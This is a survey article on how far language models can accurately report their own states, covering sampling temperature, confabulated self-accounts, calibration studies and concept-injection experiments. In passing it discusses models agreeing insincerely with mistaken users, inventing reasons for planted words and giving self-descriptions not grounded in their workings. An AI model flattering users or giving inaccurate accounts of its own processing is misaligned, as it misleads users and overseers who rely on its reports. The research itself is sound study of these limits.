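# Limits of introspection in language models: what a system can and cannot report about itself

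## What a model draws on when it describes itself

Introspection in a large language model, the kind of neural network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, is the ability to report accurately on its own states by drawing on those states. People often ask chatbots whether an answer is certain, why it took the form it did, or what the system tends to get wrong. The replies are self-reports, and they can be fluent without being accurate. Models learn to write from human text, which is full of people describing their own minds, so a model can produce a convincing account of its inner workings whether or not that account matches what happens inside it.

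Researchers have therefore turned to experiments, and they disagree about the results. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, studied Anthropic's Claude models and concluded that they have some functional awareness of their internal states, though it is highly unreliable. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, re-examined two leading kinds of experiment and found the evidence insufficient. The dispute is partly about the data, but a good part of it is about what should count as introspection, which cannot be settled without some idea of how a model runs.

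### How a model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At any given moment it can read only its context, which consists of the user's messages, its own earlier replies, and usually instructions from the company that runs the service. To produce the next token, the network runs once over the context (one forward pass) and outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A separate step, sampling, picks one token according to those probabilities. The program adds that token to the context and the network runs again, so a reply of 300 tokens takes roughly 300 forward passes.

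How random the pick is depends on a setting called temperature. The network gives each possible token *i* a score *z*, and at temperature *T* the probability of that token is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A low sampling temperature *T* concentrates the probability on the highest-scoring tokens, and a high *T* spreads it out, which makes the text more erratic. Whoever calls the model sets *T*. Comșa and Shanahan point out in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) that the model has no direct access to the value.

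A forward pass uses two sorts of numbers, weights and activations. Training sets the weights, which stay the same whatever the user types. The network uses them to compute the activations afresh from each context. The network is a stack of layers, and at each token position every layer reads from a shared vector and adds its own result to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) introduced the idea of this vector, called the residual stream. Some directions in the stream correspond to recognisable concepts, so an experimenter can add a vector for "bread" and then ask the model whether it notices anything. Lindsey calls this technique concept injection.

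Information also travels between positions. At each new token, the layers look up vectors that they computed at earlier tokens, which the software keeps in a key-value cache to avoid recomputing them. *Latent Introspection* (2026) shows what this can mean for self-reports with an experiment that altered a model's activations only while it processed the first exchange, then removed the alteration and asked about it. Any trace of the alteration could reach the answer only through the cache. A model at its fifth reply can thus draw on both the words of the first four and intermediate results of its own processing of those words. Unless an experimenter has interfered, the same weights would compute everything in the cache again from the same text.

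In pre-training, an algorithm adjusts the network's weights until it predicts the next token well across a very large body of text. Post-training then adjusts the weights further, using example dialogues and rewards, so that the model writes as a particular assistant character. Post-training markedly affects self-report. Lindsey compared standard Claude models with variants that had the same pre-trained base but were post-trained to refuse less. Some older standard models tended to decline introspective exercises, and their variants did better on them.

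After training, ordinary use does not change a model's weights. A session, meaning one conversation or task from its first token to its last, produces only text and activations. Comșa and Shanahan conclude that one can think of the model as a new instance at every turn, given the conversation so far as text. A different model given the same text would continue as if it had been the speaker all along.

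Many products seem to remember their users because they store information outside the model. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines an agentic language model as a model plus a "harness", ordinary code that builds prompts, calls tools and manages state. When an assistant brings up last week's conversation, the harness has put a note about it into the context. A company may also train a model further on past conversations, but this produces a different set of weights, and what was true of the old set may not be true of the new one.

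### Four places an answer could come from

Suppose a user opens a new session and types, "How often do you agree with users who are wrong?" The model answers that it rarely does, perhaps one time in ten, and mostly when the user sounds confident. The user has asked for a rate, the share of users' false claims that the model goes along with. What could the model's "one in ten" be based on?

A model's description of itself could rest on text in the context. In a new session, that text is only the question and any instructions before it. Forty turns into a conversation, the model could review the transcript and might find that the user made five false claims and that its replies endorsed two of them. This is evidence, but it covers only five cases from one user, and anyone with the transcript could do the same count. The count may also be wrong. If the model endorsed a false claim because it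 judged the claim true, it will probably make the same mistake on rereading and count the case as a correct agreement. The assistant's turns may also not be entirely the model's own work, since many services let a user write the start of a reply and have the model continue from there (a "prefill").

Activations could add information that the transcript lacks. While the model processes a false claim, they may carry information that the claim is false, along with information about the reply under way. A model that could report on both could flag its agreement as insincere while giving it. The cache also makes traces of earlier turns available. In one of Lindsey's experiments, a model's answer to whether it had meant to say an out-of-place word depended on its activations from before that word appeared. Activations make introspection interesting because an outsider who has only the text doesn't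 have access to them. But they are nearly useless for estimating how often a model agrees insincerely, because the present activations contain no trace of conversations with other users, and a single case can't establish a frequency.

Training can leave both dispositions and self-descriptions in a model's weights, and people often confuse the two. A disposition, such as a tendency to agree with confident users, is a fact about how the model behaves, whatever it outputs on the subject. Self-descriptions can come from pre-training text, which contains many statements about chatbots, including the complaint that they flatter their users. They can also come from post-training, which may include dialogues in which the assistant describes its own character. A self-description can be accurate even if the model is repeating what it learned from such text rather than examining itself. But it may fit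 an older model better than the present one, and post-training may have distorted it. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026) treats the distortion of self-reports by training as an urgent question because other work suggests that there is something real to distort.

A model's dispositions might inform how it describes itself. Betley and colleagues, in work that Lindsey reviews, trained models to make risky choices and found that the models then described themselves as risk-seeking. A model might also work out internally how it would reply in a hypothetical case, such as a user insisting on some error, and base its self-description on the result. So the weights are the only place inside the model that could hold information about a general tendency, but whether a given answer draws on that information has to be measured.

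Finally, someone could supply records. A researcher could run the model on a thousand prompts that contain false claims, count how often it agrees, and put the total into the context, or a harness could keep logs and retrieve them. The model would use the figure just as it would use one about another model, without introspection. For a question about rates, records are by far the best of these sources. However, the thousand prompts may not resemble what users write, and after further training the figure describes weights that are no longer in use.

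In a new session with no records, the model's answer of "one in ten" comes from its weights, through the activations that the question produces. Readers can't tell from the answer whether the number reflects a real disposition, common claims about chatbots, or only the model's ability to write plausible text.

### Confabulation

Psychologists say that people confabulate when, without intending to deceive, they give a plausible account of their own states or reasons that isn't based on those states or reasons. People do this often. Singh and colleagues cite the classic paper on the subject, Nisbett and Wilson (1977), as a reason for caution about machines.

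Comșa and Shanahan had Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro write a short poem about elephants and describe its creative process. The response listed six steps, from brainstorming to revision, and the last included the claim to have "read the poem aloud several times", which the model had no means of doing. Other steps are harder to dismiss. The claim to have chosen a simple rhyme scheme could loosely match how the rhymes in the first lines, once in the context, shaped the later ones. Comșa and Shanahan still don't count any of the account as introspection, because the most plausible explanation is that the model was imitating how human writers talk about their work.

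So a confabulated account can contain true statements, but it does not depend on what it describes. It would probably have been much the same if the poem had come about in some other way. This makes confabulation hard to detect by reading. A single sentence can also mix confabulation with accurate self-report. In one of Lindsey's trials, the experimenters injected a vector for text in capital letters, and the model correctly reported an injected thought and connected it with loudness or shouting. It added that the thought was overly intense and stood out unnaturally. The experiment could verify that the model had detected and identified the injected thought, but Lindsey warns that the rest may be embellishment encouraged by the wording of the prompt.

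### What researchers require of introspection

Comșa and Shanahan give the least demanding of the current definitions. They count a self-report as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and if a causal process links that state or mechanism to the report. The process need not be direct or private. This definition fits the view of some philosophers that people learn about their own minds much as they learn about other people's, by observation and inference.

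Three of Lindsey's four criteria for introspection are accuracy, grounding and internality. A description is grounded if it depends causally on the thing described, so that a different state would have led to a different description. A model that calls itself "a transformer-based language model" is accurate but not grounded, because it learned to produce the phrase in training and has not inspected its architecture. Internality requires that the influence not pass through the model's own output. A model may work out that a user has tricked it into breaking its rules by noticing strange replies earlier in the conversation. This inference is useful but doesn't meet the criterion, because it relies on output that any reader could see.

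Lindsey's fourth criterion, metacognitive representation, requires that a model first have an internal representation of its own state, called a second-order representation, and that its report derive from it. A report can be accurate without meeting this criterion. For example, an experimenter might stimulate a model so that it is inclined to output the word "love", then ask what it is thinking about. The model begins "I am thinking about", and the inclination makes the next word "love". The sentence is accurate and is caused by the internal state it describes, but the model need not have registered that it was thinking about love before it output the last word. Lindsey concedes that his experiments do not show second-order representations directly. Instead, he asks questions that take an extra step, such as whether the model notices any unexpected thought, because the inclination to say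 "love" would not by itself produce a "yes".

Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, start from the practical use of self-reports. In their example, an experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows the person the thermometer on waking, and the person reads it and correctly reports a fever. This counts as introspection on the lighter definition, but Song and colleagues think that it plainly is not. Asking the subject is no help if an outsider could reach the same answer by the same method. They therefore define introspection as a process that yields information about internal states more reliably than any process that uses the same amount of computation or less and is available to a third party without special knowledge of the situation. This is a form of privileged access, a way of knowing about oneself that others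 do not have.

Whether a model's self-report counts as privileged depends heavily on who the third party is. In *In-Context Neurofeedback*, Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026) imagine an observer who has only the model's input and output texts, and count a quantity as privileged if the model can reliably recover it but that observer cannot. The third party of Song and colleagues may also run the model and study its outputs, within the limit on computation. This difference matters a lot when a model is asked how often it agrees with mistaken users. An observer with a single transcript has little chance of recovering the rate, while one who may query the model a thousand times can measure it, but only with many times the computation of one short answer. A model that gave its true rate in that one answer would therefore pass the test of Song and colleagues, provided that no outside guess using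 equally little computation did as well.

Singh and colleagues accept that introspection requires privileged access, but argue that this is not enough, because every computation in a language model uses internal states. For example, a model uses its activations to classify a film review as positive, but nobody calls that introspection. They therefore also require second-order computation, which means that the report must come from a state that represents something about another state of the model, for instance that a representation has been tampered with. They compare this with "reflection" in programming. An ordinary program uses the values in its memory, while a reflective program can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on them.

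The sharpest example from Singh and colleagues is a simple detector. Injecting a vector tends to make the activations larger, so a model could contain a rule that raises the probability of "my activations were altered" whenever their size passes some threshold. Its reports would be accurate and have an internal cause that the text does not reveal, but the rule need not represent tampering. This matters even to someone who only wants a working alarm, because the rule would miss an injection that left the size unchanged and would raise a false alarm when activations were large for an innocent reason. Singh and colleagues propose checking for such failures. They would also look for signs that the internal state generalises across different abnormalities, and that later processing uses it as information about the model, for example to hedge an answer. They say that they do not have a direct test.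 They also acknowledge that Lindsey and the others they criticise define their targets in functional terms and never claimed the strong notion.

*Me, Myself, and $\pi$* (2026) defines introspection differently, as a model's latent reasoning over its own policy, meaning the way it maps situations to outputs. On that view, correctly predicting one's own reply to a hypothetical prompt is a central case. Lindsey prefers to call this self-modelling and to reserve "introspection" for access to current states. To Singh and colleagues, it may be only self-simulation, in which the model computes the reply it would give and then reads off the property in question. That can satisfy the criterion of privileged access without any second-order process.

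### A report about temperature

Comșa and Shanahan differ most plainly from Song and colleagues over sampling temperature. Comșa and Shanahan asked Gemini 1.0 Pro to write a short sentence about elephants and then judge from that sentence whether its temperature was high or low. At a temperature of 0.5, the model wrote "Elephants are the largest land animals on Earth", remarked that this was simple and factual, and answered LOW. At 1.5, it wrote of relentless hordes stampeding across flood plains for love, and answered HIGH. The temperature affects the style of the sentence, and the model then reads the sentence and bases its report on its judgement of that style. Comșa and Shanahan count this as a minimal but legitimate case of introspection.

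A temperature report that a model infers from its own output fails Lindsey's internality criterion, because it depends on text the model has already produced. It also fails the first condition of Singh and colleagues, because the evidence is visible in the context. Song and colleagues tested whether such reports meet their own standard, using two models from OpenAI's GPT-4 family and two from Google's Gemini family. They varied the temperature from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1 and asked for a factual sentence, a "crazy" sentence or one in no specified style, about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game). Whatever the real setting, every model nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, so the reports followed the style, which the prompt could dictate.

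A second study used sentences generated at temperatures of 0.5 or below and 1.5 or above, and compared each model's judgement of its own temperature with the judgements of other models given the same prompt and sentence. The models judged themselves no better than the others judged them, and no judgement beat chance. This is a problem for the lighter definition as well, because a report that is right no more often than chance may be right by luck. Comșa and Shanahan had said that they were not measuring accuracy, and the Gemini versions they used were no longer available to test. Their conceptual point still stands. A model that could reliably infer its temperature from its own prose would satisfy the causal definition while knowing nothing that an attentive reader could not also find out.

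### Contents, processes and dispositions

Much of the confusion about what models can report comes from treating self-knowledge as one thing. The user with the false claim might ask three different kinds of question. "Does my claim look wrong to you?" is about a content, something the model represents now. "Why did you agree with me a moment ago?" is about a process, how the model produced its reply. "Do you usually agree with people like me?" is about a disposition.

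Contents are the easiest of these to test, because an experimenter can inject a known concept and check the model's report against it. Under the best settings Lindsey found, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, both released in 2025, detected and named the injected concept only about 20 per cent of the time.

A process is harder to report. Each step leaves activations behind, but the model does not necessarily represent the order of the steps or which of them mattered. Lindsey notes that models can misdescribe the methods they use for calculations. He also cites an earlier case study in which the mechanism that determined whether a model recognised a name appeared to be separate from the mechanisms that retrieved facts about it. Such a model could correctly report that it knows something without having inspected the retrieval. In one of Lindsey's own experiments, the experimenters planted the concept of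 bread in a model's earlier activations, then forced it to output the word "bread" where it made no sense. When asked about the word, the model said it had intended it, so its answer did reflect the planted concept, but it then invented a reason why bread had come to mind.

Dispositions raise a different difficulty because a disposition is not an event in any single forward pass. Plunkett and colleagues trained models to make choices according to randomly generated preferences and found that the models could then report those preferences with some accuracy. Singh and colleagues consider this the most carefully controlled positive result in the field, but note that training may have stored a fact about the preferences, which the model later retrieves without monitoring any decision. A stored fact would be enough for many purposes. For example, a user who wants to know whether an assistant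 gives in to confident people could get a correct answer from a stored fact or a table of test results, but not from the model's access to its present activations, however good.

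## Reports about the current conversation and task

A model's self-reports are best grounded when they are about the current session, such as what the user asked for, which instructions apply, and what the model has already written. All of this is text in the context, and the network can attend to every part of it each time it produces a token. A model can report "you asked for under 200 words, and I have finished two of the three parts" without having to remember anything, because the request and the two finished parts are in the context.

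For the same reason, much of this is not introspection. Another model, or a person, could give the same report from the same transcript. An engineer with the full log would learn nothing from the report, but it may still tell users something new, because they often see less of the text than the model does. Many services put hidden instructions before the first message, and Comșa and Shanahan point out that the reasoning behind a self-report may be in an "inner monologue" that the user never sees.

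A model that has the text may still misread it or fail to mention the part that mattered. It may also be unable to tell who wrote which words. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) remark in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* that in their set-up a model had no way to distinguish tokens it had written from tokens someone else had supplied. Chat software labels the user's and the assistant's turns, but a label only records which turn the software put the words in. Lindsey's experiment with the planted word "bread" suggests that activations can sometimes add a clue about authorship, though an experimenter can fake it.

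### Inferring the temperature from a sentence

The sampling-temperature experiments show how a model's inference from its own text can be mistaken for introspection. Comșa and Shanahan tried several prompts before getting their correct reports. When they asked Gemini 1.0 Pro to estimate its temperature, it usually denied having one. After they reminded it that it was a language model with such a parameter, it correctly answered "relatively low" at the low setting, but it cited the consistency of its "recent responses" when it had not yet given any. At the high setting, the same prompt produced a rambling reply with no estimate. The model had text of its own to judge only when the prompt first asked it to write a sentence about elephants.

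Song and colleagues collected 567 responses per model and found that the style of that sentence dominated the reports. Its topic had a smaller effect. Three of the four models reported a high temperature more often after writing about a fictional creature than about an elephant.

In Aoki and colleagues' second study, a model judged the temperature of its own sentences, either straight after writing them or in a fresh run given only the prompt and the sentence, which is also what other models were given. No judgement beat chance. This is partly due to the design, because two thirds of the sentences came from prompts that fixed the style. A judge who always answers "high" for a crazy sentence and "low" for a factual one will be right half the time when high and low settings are equally common. So the result shows only that a prompt can easily override the effect of temperature on style, not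 that style never carries information about temperature. Aoki and colleagues' conclusion that an outside model can infer the temperature is too strong, since the outside models also did no better than guessing.

The comparison between a model and its rivals is more telling, because a model could in principle use the network's token scores to do better than an outside reader. Write $z_t(j)$ for the score of token *j* at position *t*, $x_t$ for the token actually picked, and $p_{t,j}(T)$ for the probability of token *j* at temperature *T*. The maximum-likelihood estimate of the temperature is the *T* at which

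$$\sum_t z_t(x_t) = \sum_t \sum_j p_{t,j}(T)\,z_t(j)$$

The left side is the total score of the tokens in the sentence, and the right side is the total that temperature *T* would produce on average, which falls as *T* rises. Anyone who has the scores can do this calculation, but a different model has different scores, so its estimate would be less accurate.

If models did anything like this internally, they should have judged their own sentences better than other models' sentences, and they didn't. The fresh run is the fairer test because Song and colleagues ran the later judges at a temperature of zero, whereas a model that writes at 1.5 or more also samples its verdict at that temperature, which adds noise. The fresh run had no advantage over the other models, so these models were apparently relying on general knowledge of what high-temperature text looks like.

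### Whether a model knows what it can answer

Users often want to know whether the model can do what they have just asked. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, distinguishes two ways confidence can be good. It is calibrated if answers given with 70 per cent confidence are right 70 per cent of the time, and sensitive if right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones. A model that gets 70 per cent of a test right and states 70 per cent confidence on every question is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help users decide which answers to check.

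Researchers often measure sensitivity by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success got a higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5. The Brier score combines both qualities:

$$B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i-y_i)^2$$

Here $c_i$ is the stated confidence on question *i*, and $y_i$ is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. A lower score is better.

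In early work at Anthropic, Kadavath and colleagues found that their largest models, with up to 52 billion parameters, gave well-calibrated probabilities on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format. For open questions, they had the model propose an answer and then estimate the probability that it was true. Models made better estimates after seeing several of their own alternative answers. The researchers also trained models to predict, from the question alone, whether they would answer correctly. Training on trivia carried over partly to arithmetic and code, although calibration was worse on the new tasks. The predicted probability of a correct answer also rose, appropriately, when the context included a relevant document.

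Kadavath and colleagues recognized that this might not be self-knowledge, because a model could be learning how hard a question is in general rather than whether it knows the answer itself. To check, they compared two models with similar ability but different pre-training data. Each was slightly better at predicting its own successes than the other's.

Recent models vary a lot in how well their stated confidence predicts whether their answers are right. On *ConfidenceBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 got 76 per cent of its answers right with a Brier score of 0.103 (lower is better), while the one human tester got 70.5 per cent right and scored 0.105. Opus 4.6 would have scored 0.182 by stating 76 per cent confidence every time, so its stated confidence helped distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, got 57.8 per cent right and scored 0.251, slightly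 worse than the 0.244 it would have scored by stating its average accuracy every time.

Greater capability hasn't removed overconfidence. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested models that answer questions as agents. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98 per cent confidence on almost everything and was right about 82 per cent of the time. In the buried-evidence condition, it gave a confidence below 90 only five times, and four of those answers were wrong. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that the model's lower confidence ratings were informative. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated in the clean condition and mildly overconfident in the buried one.

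These tests use questions with known answers. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, instead used open conjectures in geometric analysis. GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra chose 100 that it gave itself at least an even chance of proving or disproving, and assigned each a probability of success. An audit removed 13, and the model attempted the remaining 87. Its probabilities predicted its successes with an AUROC of 0.714, which is respectable given that it had already excluded the conjectures it thought it was unlikely to resolve. The model could not have looked up which conjectures it would solve, but an expert reading the same list might have ranked them just as well.

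### Acting on uncertainty

A model may also state a confidence level because people in its training data would sound that confident. In *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, Ackerman (2025) avoids asking models for their confidence and instead adapts a method from research on animals, which can't describe their uncertainty but can decline a trial when they are unsure.

In Ackerman's Delegate Game, a model first takes a baseline test of scientific or factual questions. It then joins a team with a simulated partner, whose results on 50 earlier questions appear in the context (Ackerman, 2026). The model either answers each new question or passes it to the partner, aiming to maximise the team's score. Nearly all the models passed more questions to a better partner, which they could do by reading the partner's results. It is harder to pass the specific questions that the model itself would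 get wrong.

Ackerman ran the game on 17 models released between early 2024 and August 2025. Ackerman mainly measured the correlation between a model's baseline result on a question and its decision to answer or pass, after removing the effect of visible signs of difficulty such as subject and length. For some models, Ackerman also removed the effect of the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer. Many models still showed a significant correlation, but it never exceeded 0.3, which corresponds to about 9 per cent of the remaining variation.

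Baseline correctness is a crude measure of uncertainty, since an unsure model can guess right. Where the data allowed, Ackerman therefore used entropy, which measures how evenly the model spread its probability over the answer options. The correlation then reached nearly 0.5 for the best model. A model deciding whether to pass has no direct access to those probabilities, but its earlier layers may carry information that corresponds to them.

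Models used what signal they had rather badly. Nearly 30 per cent of the question features that significantly predicted passing did so in the wrong direction. Several models, for instance, passed more often on questions with numerical answers, even though they did better than average on those. OpenAI's models were generally too reluctant to pass. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet made its team more accurate than the better of the two players alone, by 5.4 percentage points on one set of questions and 8.6 on another.

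Ackerman used the Second Chance Game to test whether a model can predict its own answer, which is different from recognizing that it can answer. The game shows the model a baseline question again, tells it that its earlier answer was wrong, and has it choose a different one without showing what it chose before. To succeed, the model must work out what it would say and then avoid it. A control prompt states that the earlier response was lost, which measures how often answers change anyway.

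Even the best models changed their answers only about half as often as they should have. Some might have reached that rate by adding randomness or picking implausible options, but these strategies did not explain the results of GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on either multiple-choice set. Different models did better in each of the two games, so anticipating one's answer may be a separate skill from judging one's chances of success.

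### An internal signal or the difficulty of the question?

Ackerman's controls remove much of what people would find hard, but language models may share difficulties that people don't have. Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, tested for knowledge specific to each model. They asked 20 models whether they could answer questions from six benchmarks, then had them try. When model A says it can answer a question and model B says it can't, A should tend to do better on that question if each model knows its own abilities.

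This was barely true. On a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, the average was 0.037 for general-knowledge questions and 0.025 for olympiad mathematics. Even this weak relationship disappeared when Moran and Whiting compared only models of similar overall accuracy. Another mathematics benchmark seemed to be an exception, but there the models trained in step-by-step reasoning had often solved the problem when asked whether they could. That is a sensible way to find out, and it gives the user a better answer, but the model's answer is then based on its working.

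Moran and Whiting also took one or two typical models per benchmark and asked each for the same judgement 20 times. They compared three predictors of whether the model would succeed: the share of its 20 answers that were yes, the share of all the models that had said yes, and a simple statistical classifier. The classifier used the question and the model's reasoning about its confidence, counting features such as "maybe" and "wait". The figures are AUROC scores.

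| Questions | Model | Own judgement | All models' judgement | Text classifier |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| General knowledge | Claude 3 Haiku | 0.622 | 0.750 | 0.657 |
| General knowledge | GPT-4o | 0.731 | 0.751 | 0.683 |
| Mixed subjects | GPT-4o | 0.632 | 0.630 | 0.706 |
| Law | Gemini Flash | 0.474 | 0.532 | 0.788 |
| Mathematics | GPT-4o | 0.630 | 0.742 | 0.703 |
| Olympiad mathematics | Mistral Medium 3.1 | 0.664 | 0.728 | 0.619 |
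| Scientific code | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.590 | 0.657 | 0.539 |

The other models' opinions usually predicted a model's success better than its own opinion did. In law, the model's verdict was no better than chance, even though its reasoning contained clues to the right verdict that it did not use.

Training a model to judge correctness doesn't seem to give it an advantage in judging its own answers either. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B to predict whether their own and each other's answers were correct, and Qwen predicted Llama's correctness better than Llama did. Similarly, Singh and colleagues found that classifiers with access only to the input could predict labels researchers had derived from a model's own activations as well as the model could.

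However, Moran and Whiting measured yes-or-no statements, which may not reveal all the information a network has. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) looked for such information in the activations. They trained classifiers to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either that model's activations on the question or another model's. Overall, both kinds of classifier did equally well. But models mostly succeed and fail on the same questions, which could conceal a difference, so the researchers then tested questions on which the models disagreed. For these, a model's own activations gave better predictions on factual questions but not on mathematics.

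The confidence signal is internal in the weak sense that the network computes it, but it mostly reflects how hard the question looks, which another reader could estimate. For factual recall, the signal also carries some information specific to the model, which makes sense because whether a model learned an obscure date depends on its own training. Ackerman's results may reflect some of this private information, but they could also reflect difficulty that language models share, which the controls did not remove. A model's stated confidence seems to use little of the private information.

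### Where access to the session ends

A model has access to the text the software sends it, which may be less than the user sees on screen. Long conversations and tasks can exceed the model's context window, and the software then has to drop the oldest messages or replace them with a summary. Suppose a user writes at the start, "Tidy this folder, but don't delete anything", and 200 steps later the summary reads "User wants the folder tidied". If the user now asks whether there were any restrictions, the model may answer no. It has correctly read everything available to it, but nothing in the summary shows that the restriction was left out.

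Once a sentence has been cut from the context, cached activations are unlikely to help a model recall it. If the software reruns the network on the shortened text, no trace of the sentence remains. If the software keeps the cache for later messages, some trace might survive in their activations, but a model could hardly recover the exact wording from it. A model asked about the early part of a long task is therefore likely to confabulate, because it can easily produce a plausible history. The remedy is to keep the original text and let the model look it up.

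Some facts about a session, such as the temperature and the maximum length of a reply, never enter the context. The model can at best guess them from their effects, and a length limit may have no effect until it cuts the reply off.

A company may run thousands of sessions on the same weights at once, but each has its own context and activations. Unless the harness passes messages between them, a model can't tell whether it is the only copy running or what the others are doing. If a user asks, "Are you telling everyone this?", the model can only infer what the same weights would probably produce.

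A model may not be able to report even its own name. If the instructions include the name and version, the model can read them. Otherwise it has to answer from its weights, and its pre-training text mostly predates it and describes other assistants. Post-training can teach it a name, but an updated version may learn the same name and have no way to detect the update. A service can also switch models partway through a conversation. The earlier replies then appear to the new model under the assistant's label, and if asked, it may well claim to have written them.

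## Whether models can detect changes in their own activations

A full log contains everything in a model's context, but not the model's activations. Testing whether a model can report on its activations is hard because researchers need to know independently what a correct report would be. To get around this, they have either measured something in the activations and tested whether the model can predict the result, or added something to the activations and tested whether the model notices.

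### Predicting a measurement

*Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control of Their Internal Activations* (Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model could monitor its own activations. The method is named after neurofeedback, a procedure in which people watch live readings from their own bodies and learn to regulate them. Llama 3.1 8B read short descriptions of actions, some harmless and some wrong, such as telling a crying baby that you hate her. For each description, the researchers measured how far the activations pointed in a chosen direction, and sorted the results into two groups. The model then saw labelled examples in its context and had to label new ones. Its accuracy was well above chance, which Ji-An and colleagues took as evidence that it could monitor its own activations.

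Singh and colleagues suggest that a model could tell the two groups apart from the sentences alone, without access to its activations. One of the directions came from a classifier trained to tell wrong actions from harmless ones, so the groups largely matched that distinction. To check, Singh and colleagues shuffled the right-and-wrong labels before training the classifier. This still produces a direction that a model with access to its activations could in principle report, but that direction has little to do with what the sentences mean. Accuracy fell almost to what the model would get by always giving the more common label. Ji-An and colleagues had also used the directions along which the activations varied most. For those, a simple classifier did as well as the model or better, using only the vectors that represent the tokens before any layer has processed them.

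A related study, *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, 2026), has the same weakness. Its prompts contradicted facts the model had learned, for example by claiming that the capital of France was Rome. The researchers scored how strongly the true and false answers each showed up across the layers, sorted the scores into three levels and had the model predict the level. Llama 3 70B was right 46 per cent of the time for the true answer and 54 per cent for the false one. Singh and colleagues' classifier reached 50 and 55 per cent using only the input vectors for "France" and "Rome".

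Shuffling the labels is a harsh test, though, because a model might have access only to meaningful directions, just as people can report pain but not the average activity of an arbitrary set of their neurons. Meaningful directions are also the easiest for an outsider to guess from the text. Singh and colleagues accept that some version of the method might still demonstrate privileged access. It would need to use a quantity that the model can recover but a reader of the text cannot. Neither set of directions seems to meet that requirement, since the model could hardly recover the shuffled ones and a reader could probably infer the original ones.

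In a model nobody has interfered with, the weights and the text completely determine the activations. To test whether a model can detect something it could not infer from the text, an experimenter therefore has to change the activations directly.

### Injecting a concept

Concept injection breaks it. The text stays the same while the activations change, so someone who has only the text cannot know whether anything happened. To get a vector for "bread", Lindsey runs the model on the request "Tell me about bread" and records the residual stream at one layer, at the last token before the reply. He then subtracts the average of the same recording for many other words, which removes whatever all such requests have in common:

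$$v_{\text{bread}} = a_{\text{bread}} - \bar{a}$$

In a new session, he adds a multiple of this vector to the residual stream at the same layer, at every token position *t* from just before the question to the end of the reply:

$$h'_t = h_t + \alpha\, v_{\text{bread}}$$

The model usually detects nothing when the injection strength, $\alpha$, is too low, and the concept dominates its response when $\alpha$ is too high. After a strong injection of "vegetables", the model just wrote that fruits and vegetables were good for it, and still stronger injections often produced garbled text. Strengths of 2 and 4 worked best for Claude Opus 4.1, at a layer about two thirds of the way through the network.

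The model is told that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into it and will do so on half of the trials. It is then asked whether it detects one and, if so, what the thought is about. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, grades the answers. An answer counts as a hit if it is coherent, names the right concept, and claims a detection before mentioning that concept.

It matters whether a model reports an injected concept before or after mentioning it, because adding a concept vector tends to make the model write about that concept. Once it has written the word, the model can notice that the word is out of place and infer that someone has tampered with its activations. In one trial with "amphitheaters", the model denied detecting anything, described its mental state as its "typical amphitheaters", and only then corrected itself. Any attentive reader could have made the same inference from the text.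 A reply that opens with "Yes, I detect an injected thought" cannot be based on that inference, because the text so far contains nothing unusual.

Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded in about 20 per cent of trials at the best layer and strength, counting only hits in this strict sense. The standard Claude models raised no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection, although some of the variants trained to refuse less raised many. In one type of failure, the model denied detecting a thought when "ocean" was injected, but added that the ocean remained calm and undisturbed, so the concept affected its wording even though the model did not report it. Abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal" were the easiest to detect.

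The results depended heavily on telling the model what to look for. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, injection raised the share of affirmative answers from 20 to 42 per cent, but just 2 of 50 answers showed any sign of the concept. That result is more relevant to whether a model would volunteer a warning about tampering than the 20 per cent detection rate under the more explicit prompt.

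### Recalling an earlier state

In that test, the injection continues while the model answers. Lindsey also tested whether a model could report on a state from earlier in the session. He injected an unrelated concept while the model read a sentence, then asked it either to name the word it was thinking about or to repeat the sentence. Every model he tested could do both well above chance, so the injection had not replaced the text or been mistaken for part of it. This is weaker evidence than a detection, because the injection could make a model name the concept without the model detecting anything. The result was also fragile, since the Opus models did much worse without the instruction to answer immediately.

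The experiment with the planted word "bread" is more informative. Without an injection, models usually called the word an accident. Injecting the concept "bread" before the planted word made Opus 4.1 more likely to say it had meant the word, and injecting an unrelated concept had a weaker effect. Injecting "bread" only after the planted word had no similar effect. Opus 4.1 was apparently comparing the word with traces of what it had been about to say.

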